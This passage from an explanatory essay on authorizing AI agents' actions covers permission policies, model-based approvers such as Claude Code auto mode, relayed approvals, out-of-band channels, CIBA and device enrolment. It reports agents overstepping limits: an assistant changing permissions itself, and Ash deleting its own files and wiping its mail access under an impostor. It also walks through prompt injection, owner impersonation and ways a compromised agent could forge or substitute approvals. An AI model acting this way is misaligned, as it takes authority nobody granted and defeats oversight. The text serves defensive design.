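| An organisation's written policy | By editing it, if the agent can reach the file | Whatever its authors could permit |
| A second model | Through any text that the agent wrote or passed on | Only what someone entitled has let it approve |
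| Another agent reporting a yes | By prompting the report, or misreading it | Nothing of its own |

### Users, owners and written rules

At a small firm, the user and the owner of the resource are often the same person, which makes it easy to miss that the roles are different. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a case where they were different people. His team was testing an office assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request.

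Vuppala then gives the example of an invented employee, Emily, who wants to view a client's usage dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who she is, and her confirmation lets the agent file one request for viewing access. Company policy determines whether she may request access. A designated approver decides whether she gets it, and a separate program makes the change. That program takes the account, dashboard and access level from the stored request, ignoring any values the agent supplies for them, and checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

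While the request is pending, Emily tells the agent that the owner is out and asks it to just give her access. The application should refuse, because she has no authority to grant access to the dashboard. This is true even though her wish is genuine and the agent has understood it correctly, and it would still be true if a fingerprint check proved that she said yes.

It is harder for an agent to influence a written policy than to influence a person, because whoever wrote the policy decided before any forged email arrived. But a policy has no more authority than the person who wrote it. If the owner lets the bookkeeper approve payments of up to 1,000 euros, a payment rule written by the bookkeeper can't cover an invoice for 4,200 euros.

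### Evidence and authority

The joinery's supplier register is evidence of which account to pay, but it can't authorize a payment. Zhou and Zhang illustrate the same distinction with an agent that has to send an approved summary to a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as the partner's contact, and a document that the agent retrieves contains a request to copy in Bob as well. The agent can send the summary to Alice, because the directory supplies a detail that the grant left open, but it can't copy in Bob, because the document has no authority to add a recipient.

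This holds even if the document is accurate and Bob would be a sensible person to include. Calling a source "trusted" is incomplete without saying what for. The directory is good evidence of which address belongs to whom, but a note in it saying "always copy Bob" would no more authorize copying him than the retrieved document does.

If a grant is a set of permitted operations, settling a choice selects a member of the set, while widening the grant adds to it. The exact wording of the grant can determine which of these an agent is doing. Suppose the directory now shows that Alice has left and Carol has replaced her. Under a grant to send the summary "to the partner's contact", sending it to Carol settles a choice. Under a grant to send it "to Alice", the same email needs a wider grant, although most principals would probably be happy with it. The agent could easily lose this difference when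 it paraphrases the instruction.

Evidence can also cause harm even when it carries no authority. Anyone who can edit the directory can redirect the summary, and no check for a widened grant will detect the change. The directory therefore has to be about as hard for the agent to alter as the grant itself.

A principal can give a document limited authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang's example is a grant that lets an agent follow a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions. Because someone entitled to authorize the list has done so, it counts as an instruction, but only for those actions.

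### Progent's rule for widening

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) turns the distinction into a mechanical rule: software can narrow an agent's permissions automatically, but widening them requires approval. The system sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule in its policy allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the arguments. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

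Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ takes effect without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether the new permissions all lie inside the old set, for every tool and every possible argument. Counting permissions would miss a substitution. If an update replaced account 0071 with a forger's account, the agent would still have one permitted account, but that account was not in the old set, so the update would need approval.

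In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task in it is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Allowing the agent to read the messages and to post to Slack would both widen the policy, so the update requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically to posts addressed to that name. One recent message contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the policy-writing model to propose allowing outgoing email, the solver detects another widening.

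The solver can't distinguish these two widenings, because both began with an email that the agent read. It establishes that somebody must decide, but not who or what they should decide. Shi and colleagues tried four arrangements on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions.

| Arrangement | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
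| A first policy that never changes | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every widening refused | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Updates allowed, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 1.0 per cent mostly measures how well the policy-writing model resisted the planted instructions. It is not evidence for the approval rule, because nobody refused a widening in the arrangement that produced it. Shi and colleagues chose that arrangement as a worst case, to represent a user who agrees to everything. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects to this dependence on a model, because hostile text in a tool's output might cause the model to relax the policy. The solver addresses this objection only if someone is willing to refuse a widening.

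Reviewing permission changes need not take a person much time. In the experiment, only 6 per cent of policy updates widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval, and the rest went through automatically. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a person who approves carelessly or sets an ambiguous task can still allow more than the task needs.

In Progent, an organisation, a developer and a user can also each write fixed rules, which the software applies in order of priority. If the organisation forbids an operation, no lower rule can allow it, and if the organisation's rules don't cover the operation, the next set applies. An explicit permission at the top also overrides a prohibition further down, so a user could not stop an agent from reading files that the organisation had expressly allowed it to read. Whether that is right depends on whose files they are, which a single order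 of priority can't take into account.

### Policies that a model derives from the task

In Progent, a model writes the first policy, and the user does not list any tools or arguments. Whether such a policy still counts as issued from outside depends on what the model reads when writing it. For the first policy, the model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It later decides whether the policy may need an update from the tool call alone, and sees the call's result only when it drafts the new policy.

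*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that also sets its limits early. Before any repository text or tool output is available, CapScope predicts which permissions the task will need. The host software validates the prediction and uses it to cap permissions for the whole task, including any work the agent hands to other agents.

In Conseca, the system introduced in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a model writes a policy from the user's request and any context that developers consider safe from attackers. If the developer trusts the email addresses of a monitored company domain, for instance, the model can restrict the agent to emailing `myteam@work.com` instead of anyone at `work.com`. More context gives a tighter policy, but it also gives an attacker more places from which to influence the policy.

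MiniScope starts from a proposed plan and selects permissions to cover it. It uses the scopes of OAuth, a common standard under which services issue tokens for named kinds of access. Broader scopes contain narrower ones. If several combinations would cover the plan, an optimization program picks the one with the lowest penalty under a scoring model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is a single best answer. Suppose an agent could find a client's address by reading either the user's calendar or contacts. Neither permission contains the other, so whoever set the penalties has in effect decided which one the user grants. MiniScope also takes the proposed plan as given, however intrusive it is.

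Progent's first policy and CapScope's ceiling come closer to outside authorization, because nothing the agent later reads can affect them. This protects well against planted instructions but less well against misunderstanding, because the model must still interpret what the user wanted, as the agent would otherwise have had to do. If the model interprets "sort out the timber bill" as including disputing the bill, the policy will allow the agent to dispute it.

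Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless, but it may also contain an attacker's text. If the joinery's owner pastes in the forged email and adds "please deal with this", the forger's account number becomes part of the request from which the model derives the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a manipulated prompt may ask PAuth, another system that derives permissions from ordinary language, for more than the user intended.

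A derived policy is best treated as a draft that becomes the user's decision once the user reads and confirms it. Conseca makes this easier by giving reasons for its constraints in plain language. An unconfirmed policy is a guess at the user's decision, but it is much harder for an attacker to influence than the agent's own guess.

### Models that approve actions

Some products now use a second model to decide whether to allow individual actions as they come up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a classifier model decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, the company extended it to most Claude apps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a comparable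 mode called Auto-review.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, edits inside the project folder and anything covered by a user's narrower rules go ahead without the approver. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where hostile instructions usually arrive.

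This makes the approver considerably more independent than one that reads everything, and may also make it more accurate. When Anthropic left in the text that this design removes, the approver did worse at recognizing actions that went too far. An approver that saw only tool calls missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With that text removed, however, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named the job, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

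The approver works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no, erring towards blocking, and the model then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
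| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions were ones that an Anthropic employee had refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. Because there were only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the approver treated this evidence of what the user wanted as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

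Agents also get more than one attempt, so a miss rate for single actions understates what a persistent agent can get past an approver. After a refusal, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the agent or hands the decision to a person. If an agent made three forbidden attempts and the approver had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts at the same thing are unlikely to be independent and agents often choose something safer.

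The main argument for model approvers is that the people they replace are poor at the job. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode stopped a command that the person had approved, and in only 6 did the person refuse a command that auto mode had allowed.

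The gap is so large that only a very unusual set of testers would explain it. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the approver is known to struggle with deciding whether a user's words cover an action. The study did not measure the advantage a person has in that decision from remembering what they meant by "clean up".

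Anthropic's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, injections succeeded against recent Claude models with no approver only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so auto mode had very little to prevent. Apollo Research, a safety company, ran a harder test by attacking the approver directly. The miss rate in that test fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements.

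A stress test summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* produced far worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was, among other things. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81.0 per cent) and blocked 19.8 per cent of the actions within it. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sends to the approver, but among the actions it does send, the miss rate was still 70.3 per cent. The scenarios ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and stress tests use hard cases, so this rate is not a reasonable estimate for ordinary use. The gap between 17 and 81 per cent shows how much a miss rate depends on which cases are tested.

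An accurate approver may still lack the authority to decide. Hightower (2026) observes that if a company's controls require the developer to approve each action, auto mode breaks that rule as soon as it becomes the default, however good the classifier is. A model can approve only what someone with that authority has allowed it to approve. A developer can let it approve actions on the developer's own code, but not on company servers that the developer doesn't control.

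Anthropic keeps some decisions for people. For example, the approver is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An approval passed on by another agent

Suppose the joinery uses one agent to read email and another to pay bills. The email agent reports that the owner has approved the merchant's new account. The owner has the authority to approve it, but the payment agent has received only a report from the email agent, which does not have that authority.

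Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes principals from other inputs. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their principal. Whatever they send back is an ordinary input, like a search result, and Claude should treat any instruction in it as information. So if the payment agent directs the email agent and receives the message "the owner has approved this" from it, the payment agent should treat the message as a report that an approval exists.

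Messages in the other direction are harder to handle. If the payment agent works under the email agent, the same sentence comes from its principal. Anthropic met this problem in auto mode. A directing agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorized to the approver watching the subordinate agent. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the directing agent hands it over, while it is still recognizable as an agent's choice. It also reviews the subordinate's actions before the results go back, but this review only adds a warning.

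Two further rules in the constitution help with relayed approvals. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can't give their users more trust than they have themselves, and an agent relaying an approval should be under the same limit. Claude should also be wary of an unverified message that claims to come from an operator and asks for wider permissions, but can be less wary if the message asks for more caution. At the joinery, the payment agent could therefore act on a relayed "stop" straight away but would need to check a relayed "go ahead".

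OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also bases an instruction's authority on its source. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each carry their own level of authority. An agent doesn't acquire the user's level by repeating what the user said. But both companies' documents work by guiding the model's judgement, so even a model that applies them correctly still has to decide whether a message is genuine.

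An agent that relays an approval honestly can still change what was approved. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent's summary may blend facts with an approval and lose track of who said what, so that permission to send a report to one recipient becomes general permission to send it. They suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original statement and checking whether its source had the right to approve the action. For the joinery, that would mean looking up the owner's approval where the owner recorded it. If the record is there and covers the new account, the payment agent can rely on it and ignore the email agent's message, but it can't accept the message in place of a missing record.

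## When a channel is out of the agent's reach

If the record holds no approval, someone has to ask the owner for one. An agent that can write to the channel used for the question and answer can answer in the owner's place.

### From telephone lines to login codes

The telephone network began moving to out-of-band signalling in the 1970s, partly because hobbyists were using electronic "blue boxes" to imitate the control tones and avoid long-distance charges.

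A channel is out-of-band only in relation to a particular party. After the move, a caller with a blue box could no longer reach the signals, but someone with access to the signalling network could. The network that now sets up most of the world's calls has known weaknesses. In May 2017 the mobile operator O2 Telefónica in Germany confirmed that attackers had exploited them to get around login codes and withdraw customers' money.

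Login codes are now the most familiar use of the term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for logging in to government services in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines describe an out-of-band device, such as a phone, as one that the user possesses and controls, and that communicates with the service over a channel separate from the login. A short-lived code links the two channels. Either the phone receives the code and the user types it into the computer, or the computer displays the code and the user enters it on the phone.

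NIST warns that out-of-band codes do not resist phishing. If a user types a password and a code into a fake bank page, whoever runs the page can pass both on to the real bank. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) observes that the password and code then amount to a single factor against that attacker. A user who pastes a code into an agent's chat puts the agent in the same position as the fake page, because the code goes back through the agent even though it arrived on a separate device.

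### Independence from the agent

Kodathala and colleagues therefore define independence relative to the agent's reach. They write $\text{Reach}(A)$ for this reach, which includes the whole machine that agent $A$ runs on. If $C$ is the set of places through which a question and its answer pass, the simplest definition of an out-of-band channel is

$$C \cap \text{Reach}(A) = \varnothing.$$

The channel $C$ starts at the screen that displays the question and ends at the enforcement point that acts on the answer. Whether $C$ is out of the agent's reach depends on what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely, however unlikely that is. If the agent could write "the owner approves" into the record, the record is within its reach, even if the agent would never do so.

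In practice, an approval consists of a prompt that shows the user something, the user's response, and a check that accepts or rejects it. Kodathala and colleagues list six ways a compromised agent could interfere with this process.

| The approval is | if the agent can | For example, at the joinery |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | see an accepted response, or reconstruct one | The approval code arrives in the mailbox that the agent searches |
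| Forgeable | compute an accepted response without the user | The agent's machine holds the secret that generates the owner's codes |
| Answerable | write on the channel that carries the response | The owner says "yes" in a chat where the agent can add messages |
| Overlayable | choose what the prompt shows, other than by changing the operation or in an area marked as untrusted | The prompt describes the payment in the agent's words |
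| Substitutable | use a response to one operation to run a different one | The owner approves account 0071 and the agent pays another |
| Replayable | make one response count twice, or in another session | One "yes" pays the invoice twice |

An approval with any of these weaknesses is, in their terms, "single-factor with respect to the agent". Moving the answer to a separate channel can stop the agent from reading, forging or giving it, but doesn't change who writes the question. Preventing substitution and replay requires tying each approval to one exact operation.

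Taken literally, the definition of "readable" is too strict, because seeing a response is a problem only when the agent can then use it, as it can with a code. Kodathala and colleagues built the step-up gateway, which asks for approval on the user's phone before it runs an agent's riskier tool calls. In their mathematical model of the gateway, the agent sees every signature the phone produces, and the approvals are still secure because each signature is good for only one request. An owner's signature could even pass through the agent on its way to the bank, since the agent might fail to deliver it but couldn't alter it.

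A channel with none of the six weaknesses can still carry a bad decision. If the prompt accurately displays the forger's account number and the owner approves the payment, the money goes to the forger.

### Six hard cases

Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. Those approvals take quite different routes.

The simplest approval channel is a "yes" typed in the agent's chat. If the enforcement point looks for that "yes" in the conversation, it reads text that the agent's own software put together, so a compromised agent could add the line itself. A more careful design gets the user's messages, and the account that sent each one, directly from the chat service. The agent then can't write the answer, but it still wrote the question, and a bare "yes" doesn't identify which question it answers.

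A one-time code pasted to the agent is harder to fake but just as easy to misuse. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests of approval by code, a compromised agent that changed a call's arguments after approval succeeded every time, because the code contains no information about the call it unlocks. Some phones also copy text messages to their owner's computer, where an agent running on that computer may be able to read the code without anyone pasting it. The reverse method, in which the user types a code from the computer into the phone, is better in one respect because the agent gains nothing by reading the code. However, the agent could still display the code for a different request from the one the user has in mind.

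It is less clear whether a passkey on the agent's own machine is out of the agent's reach. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device signs a random challenge with the private key, usually after a fingerprint or PIN, and the service checks the signature with the public key. Kodathala and colleagues say that a passkey on the agent's host gives no independence. If the private key is in a chip that signs only after a fingerprint, the agent cannot forge an approval. But the chip does not display what it is signing, so the owner has to trust the page on the screen, which the agent's machine draws. The owner might touch the sensor to pay the merchant and sign something else, so the approval is overlayable.

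A phone prompt has the same weakness if the agent writes its text, even though the phone is a separate machine. The owner's tap goes from the phone to the server, and the agent can neither see it nor imitate it. But the owner is approving a description of the tool call that the server will run, and the agent can make that description misleading unless trusted code writes the approval screen.

Many toolkits let a developer supply a callback, a function that runs before a tool does and can ask a person for approval. It usually runs in the same process as the rest of the agent. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits and counted such callbacks as within the agent's reach by definition. They didn't test whether an agent could interfere with one, and they left this item out of their measured totals. Whether the classification is fair depends on the agent's tools. A model that can only call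 `make_payment` has no obvious way to change the program that runs it. But a coding agent with a command line on the same machine may be able to edit the callback or restart the program without it. Developers tend to add tools over time, and a new tool may bring the callback within the agent's reach.

If the agent can post from the owner's messaging account, it can approve its own requests. If it can post only from its own account, and the enforcement point checks the sender's permanent account number, it can't approve them by posting in the same channel. Even an owner who would never give the agent the bank password may overlook that access to email can also let it approve its own requests. The joinery's agent reads the owner's mailbox, so it can read an approval link sent there. If opening the link is enough to approve the request, an agent with a web browser can do that too.

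### Checking an owner over the channel in doubt

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine and an email account, and took instructions on Discord, a chat service. The agents had unrestricted command-line access and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The study was designed to find possible failures and did not estimate how often they occur.

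In one case, a researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel, but Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. There Ash accepted the name and tone as proof that the researcher was Chris. It deleted its memory and configuration files, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access.

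The agents resisted several researchers' attempts to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent account number in an agent's instructions, so that it can check the number in any channel. This would probably have stopped the impersonator. But the impersonator got Ash to rewrite its own instructions, so the number would be safer in software that the agent cannot change.

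In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts, and told the agents to ignore the impostor. Both agents recognized this as a manipulation attempt and refused. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was really Andy, and took the reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof.

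The agents were right about the email, but the reply could not have shown it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{hijacked} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{hijacked})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{hijacked})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{genuine})}.$$

An impostor in control of the account would have sent much the same reply as Andy, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the reply barely changes the odds that someone had hijacked the account. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as a second opinion, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

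When the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph, Doug objected that this would let the sender decide what counted as proof. Shapira and colleagues consider the objection sound, but point out that refusing such evidence would also shut out a real owner who had lost access to both accounts. To settle the matter, Andy and his agents would have needed another channel, arranged before any doubt arose.

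Kodathala and colleagues also cite a third case, though it is weaker evidence about channels. A researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Ash asked twice for confirmation, and the researcher agreed both times. Ash then wiped its own access to its mail, but the email remained on the provider's server. Nobody had impersonated Chris. The researcher had no right to approve the reset, so a separate channel would have helped only because it would have led to Chris.

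In all three cases, the answer went to the agent rather than to an enforcement point, so even a perfect channel would have left the decision to the agent.

### CIBA, message by message

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for sending such a question to a user's phone and returning the answer through a server. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies it as an extension of OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in. Its examples include a call centre that wants to identify a caller and a customer who uses a phone to authorize a payment at a shop. Kodathala and colleagues report that CIBA is now also used to approve individual actions by agents.

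Three parties take part: the client, which is the software requesting permission; the OpenID provider, a server that can identify the user; and the authentication device, usually the user's phone. The name includes "backchannel" because the client and the provider communicate directly, not through the user's browser.

Suppose the joinery's agent wants to pay the 4,200 euros. The client first proves its identity to the provider and sends a request with the scope (the kind of access it wants) and exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as an email address or phone number. The request can also include a short "binding message" for the user to read, a secret "user code" and a preferred time limit.

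The provider checks the request and immediately returns an identifier, which must be too random to guess, along with the identifier's lifetime (120 seconds in the specification's example). This response only acknowledges the request and does not give the client permission. The provider then contacts the owner's phone, confirms the owner's identity, and obtains a decision.

The client can learn the result in one of three ways, which it chooses when it registers with the provider. It can poll the provider until the result is ready, by default no more than once every five seconds. Alternatively, the provider can ping the client when a result is waiting, or push the result to it directly. If the owner agreed, the result includes an access token that the client can present to the payment service. If the owner refused, the result is an error. The client can exchange a request identifier for tokens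 only once.

If the agent's own software is the client, it has very different amounts of influence at each stage.

| Stage | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|
| Request | The scope, the person to ask, the binding message and the timing |
| Acknowledgement | Nothing useful, as the identifier has no value until the owner agrees |
| Prompt on the phone | The binding message |
| The owner's answer | Nothing, unless the agent can operate the phone |
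| Token | How to use it, within its scope and until it expires |

CIBA therefore keeps the answer out of the agent's reach, but the agent still controls much of the request, including who receives it. The provider has to check that the hint identifies a valid user, but that user may have no right to approve this payment. If the bookkeeper can approve only up to 1,000 euros, an agent could still send the request for 4,200 euros to the bookkeeper's phone, and something other than the CIBA exchange would have to enforce the limit.

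The client's screen and the user's phone both display the binding message, so the user can tell that the prompt on the phone belongs to the current transaction. In the specification's example, the message is just "W4SCT". This check suits shops better than agents, because when an agent supplies the message for both screens, a match shows that the prompt came from that agent but not what the agent will do with the permission.

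People may not compare the two messages. NIST used to allow logins in which the user compared codes from two channels and then approved on the phone, but it stopped because users were approving without comparing. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated prompts until someone approved one to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other. This rule covers logins, but approving without comparing would also make a binding message useless.

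The Australian digital identity service ConnectID (2026) requires the binding message in its version of CIBA and uses it to state the request's purpose in readable text. This tells the user more than "W4SCT" does, but if an agent writes the text, the prompt becomes overlayable.

The user code is meant to prevent unwanted prompts. Only the user knows it, and the client must ask for it each time and not store it. But if the owner types the code into the agent's chat, it stays in the agent's context, and the ban on storing it becomes one more instruction that the agent is supposed to follow.

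An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A provider can tie a token to the client's key so that a thief can't use it, but this doesn't protect against the client itself. Kodathala and colleagues add that CIBA produces no user signature over the request details, and that the requesting side supplies those details.

Most of these problems become less serious if the client is a separate gateway, outside the agent's reach, that writes the request from the tool call and keeps the token. The step-up gateway divides the work similarly, though it doesn't use CIBA. It sends the approval page straight to the owner's phone and gives the agent only an identifier and the outcome. With the agent's explanation left off the page, the agent can change what the owner reads only by requesting a different operation. This was the condition for an independent issuer.

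### Enrolling the first device

All of this assumes that the server has correctly recorded which phone belongs to the owner. If it accepts the first device that anyone registers in the owner's name, a compromised agent could register its own passkey and then approve its own payments. Every later signature check would pass, because it would compare the signature with the agent's key.

Kodathala and colleagues call this enrolment squatting. Their gateway prevents it by requiring a one-time token, delivered out-of-band, before it accepts a user's first passkey. To test the effect of this rule, they modelled the gateway in Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that could break a protocol. With the rule in place, and assuming that the user reads an accurate approval screen, they proved that an operation can run under an approval only if the user approved that operation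 beforehand.

Without the rule, that guarantee failed, and so did the guarantee that the user's own device had signed anything. Dropping either of the other two assumptions did less damage. If the user believes the agent's explanation instead of the screen, or if the screen shows the wrong operation, the user may approve something harmful, but the signature still correctly identifies the operation the device signed. None of the other designs that Kodathala and colleagues attacked enrols devices, so this result shows why the rule is necessary but not how often real products lack it.

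The enrolment token also has to reach the owner out of band. If the gateway emails it, the joinery's agent can read it. The chain of trust has to begin with something the agent could not have accessed. For example, the owner could register the phone before anyone connects the agent, or an administrator could hand over the enrolment link in person.

Replacing a lost phone raises the problem again. A message saying "I've lost my phone, please register this one" doesn't show whether the owner or an impostor sent it, because both would write the same thing. An owner who registered a spare device at the start can use it to approve the replacement.

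### When the separate phone made no difference

Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether a second device adds any protection. They compared the full step-up gateway with a version that displayed the same approval screen on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. In both versions, trusted code wrote the screen from the tool call. They tested 28 attack scenarios with five kinds of simulated approver, and the two versions gave the same result in 137 of the 140 combinations. The versions also matched in every comparison on AgentDojo, where the researchers replayed 609 pairs, each made up of an ordinary task and a planted attack.

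The phone did not cause the other three differences either. All three came from a scenario in which the agent tried to use a standing permission for a new recipient it didn't cover. Only the full gateway let approvers create such permissions, through an "allow similar" option. For an approver who sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, this option reduced the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero. For a careless approver, who often agreed without reading, it increased the rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one "yes" to a standing permission also covered its later uses.

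The researchers report this as a negative result and explain that their tests compromised the agent but never the display of the machine it ran on, so a trusted screen on that machine was bound to do as well as one on a phone. They define the agent's reach to include the machine, but the simulated agent never used that part of its reach.

A little algebra shows what the tests left out. Let $p$ be the share of attacks in which the agent controls the machine's display, and $q$ the success rate of all other attacks. If controlling the display always lets the agent get its way, and the phone is safe from it, then

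$$\text{benefit of the phone} = \bigl[p + (1-p)q\bigr] - q = p(1-q).$$

In the experiments $p$ was zero, so the benefit was zero whatever $q$ was. If the agent controlled the display in 5 per cent of attacks and 3 per cent of the others succeeded, the phone would prevent nearly 5 successes in every 100 attacks. Nobody knows the real value of $p$, and it surely varies. It should be close to zero for an agent that can only call a few fixed tools, and much higher for one with a command line on the computer where its owner reads the prompts.

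The case for a second device therefore rests mainly on the possibility that an attacker takes over the agent's machine. The one other reason Kodathala and colleagues give is that an outsider can check a signature from the owner's phone. If the joinery later denied having approved a payment, the bank could verify the signature without trusting the gateway's records. Using a phone might also affect how carefully people read requests, but simulated approvers can't show this, and the researchers haven't tested it with people.

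The second device can be a computer, as long as the agent has no access to it. The agents in the Discord study ran on rented virtual machines, separate from their owners' laptops. If the joinery's agent runs on a remote server, an approval page on the office computer may be as far out of its reach as a phone would be. If the owner then lets the agent use the browser on that computer, approvals will have to move to the phone.

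## Checking each action against written rules before it runs

The joinery's owner cannot answer the phone for every step the agent takes. Written rules can settle most steps instead, if a program outside the agent checks each tool call against them before the call runs.

So far, "pre-action" has meant only that a decision arrives before the operation takes effect. That is slightly too loose, because developers also train a model and choose its tools before it acts. A pre-action decision has to concern one proposed action, so

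$$t_{\text{proposal}} < t_{\text{decision}} < t_{\text{effect}}.$$

A rule can be years old, but something has to apply it to each call after the agent proposes that call. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which a system can still refuse a proposed action. That point sometimes comes earlier than it seems. For example, a web search sends its search terms to another company. If the terms include a customer's name, sending the request discloses it, so a check on the search results would come too late.

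### One charge and five safeguards

Suppose an agent may make charges of up to 100 dollars, and it tries to charge 500.

| Safeguard | When it works | What happens to the 500-dollar charge |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before anyone deploys the agent | The model is less likely to attempt it |
| Screening by a second model | Before the call runs | The screener may stop it, if it knows the limit |
| A written rule | Before the call runs | The rule refuses it, because 500 is more than 100 |
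| A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can use | While the tool runs | It goes through if the sandbox allows traffic to the payment service |
| An audit | Afterwards | Somebody finds it once the money has gone |

The written rule works best here because the limit is a number and the tool call contains the amount to compare with it. A screening model, such as the approver in Claude Code's auto mode, would probably catch such a clear case too, but nobody can be sure of its answer in advance. A sandbox could stop the charge by blocking the payment service, but that would also stop every charge the agent is allowed to make.

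Other safeguards work better in other cases. A rule about amounts will allow a 90-dollar charge to a fraudster, which a screening model might flag. If a permitted tool malfunctions and reads files it shouldn't, the rule has already let it run, and only the sandbox limits the damage.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification that Uchi Uchibeke published in March 2026, is an example of such a rule check. It consists of a passport for each agent, a rule pack for each kind of action, and a function that combines them into a decision.

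The passport is a signed record that identifies the agent and its owner. It lists the kinds of operation the agent may perform, any limits on them (such as an amount per transaction or a set of allowed recipients), and an assurance level, which reflects how well the agent's identity has been verified. It corresponds to the agent's row in the access matrix. The specification calls the permitted operations "capabilities", but the checking program looks them up in a list; they are not unforgeable tokens that the agent presents.

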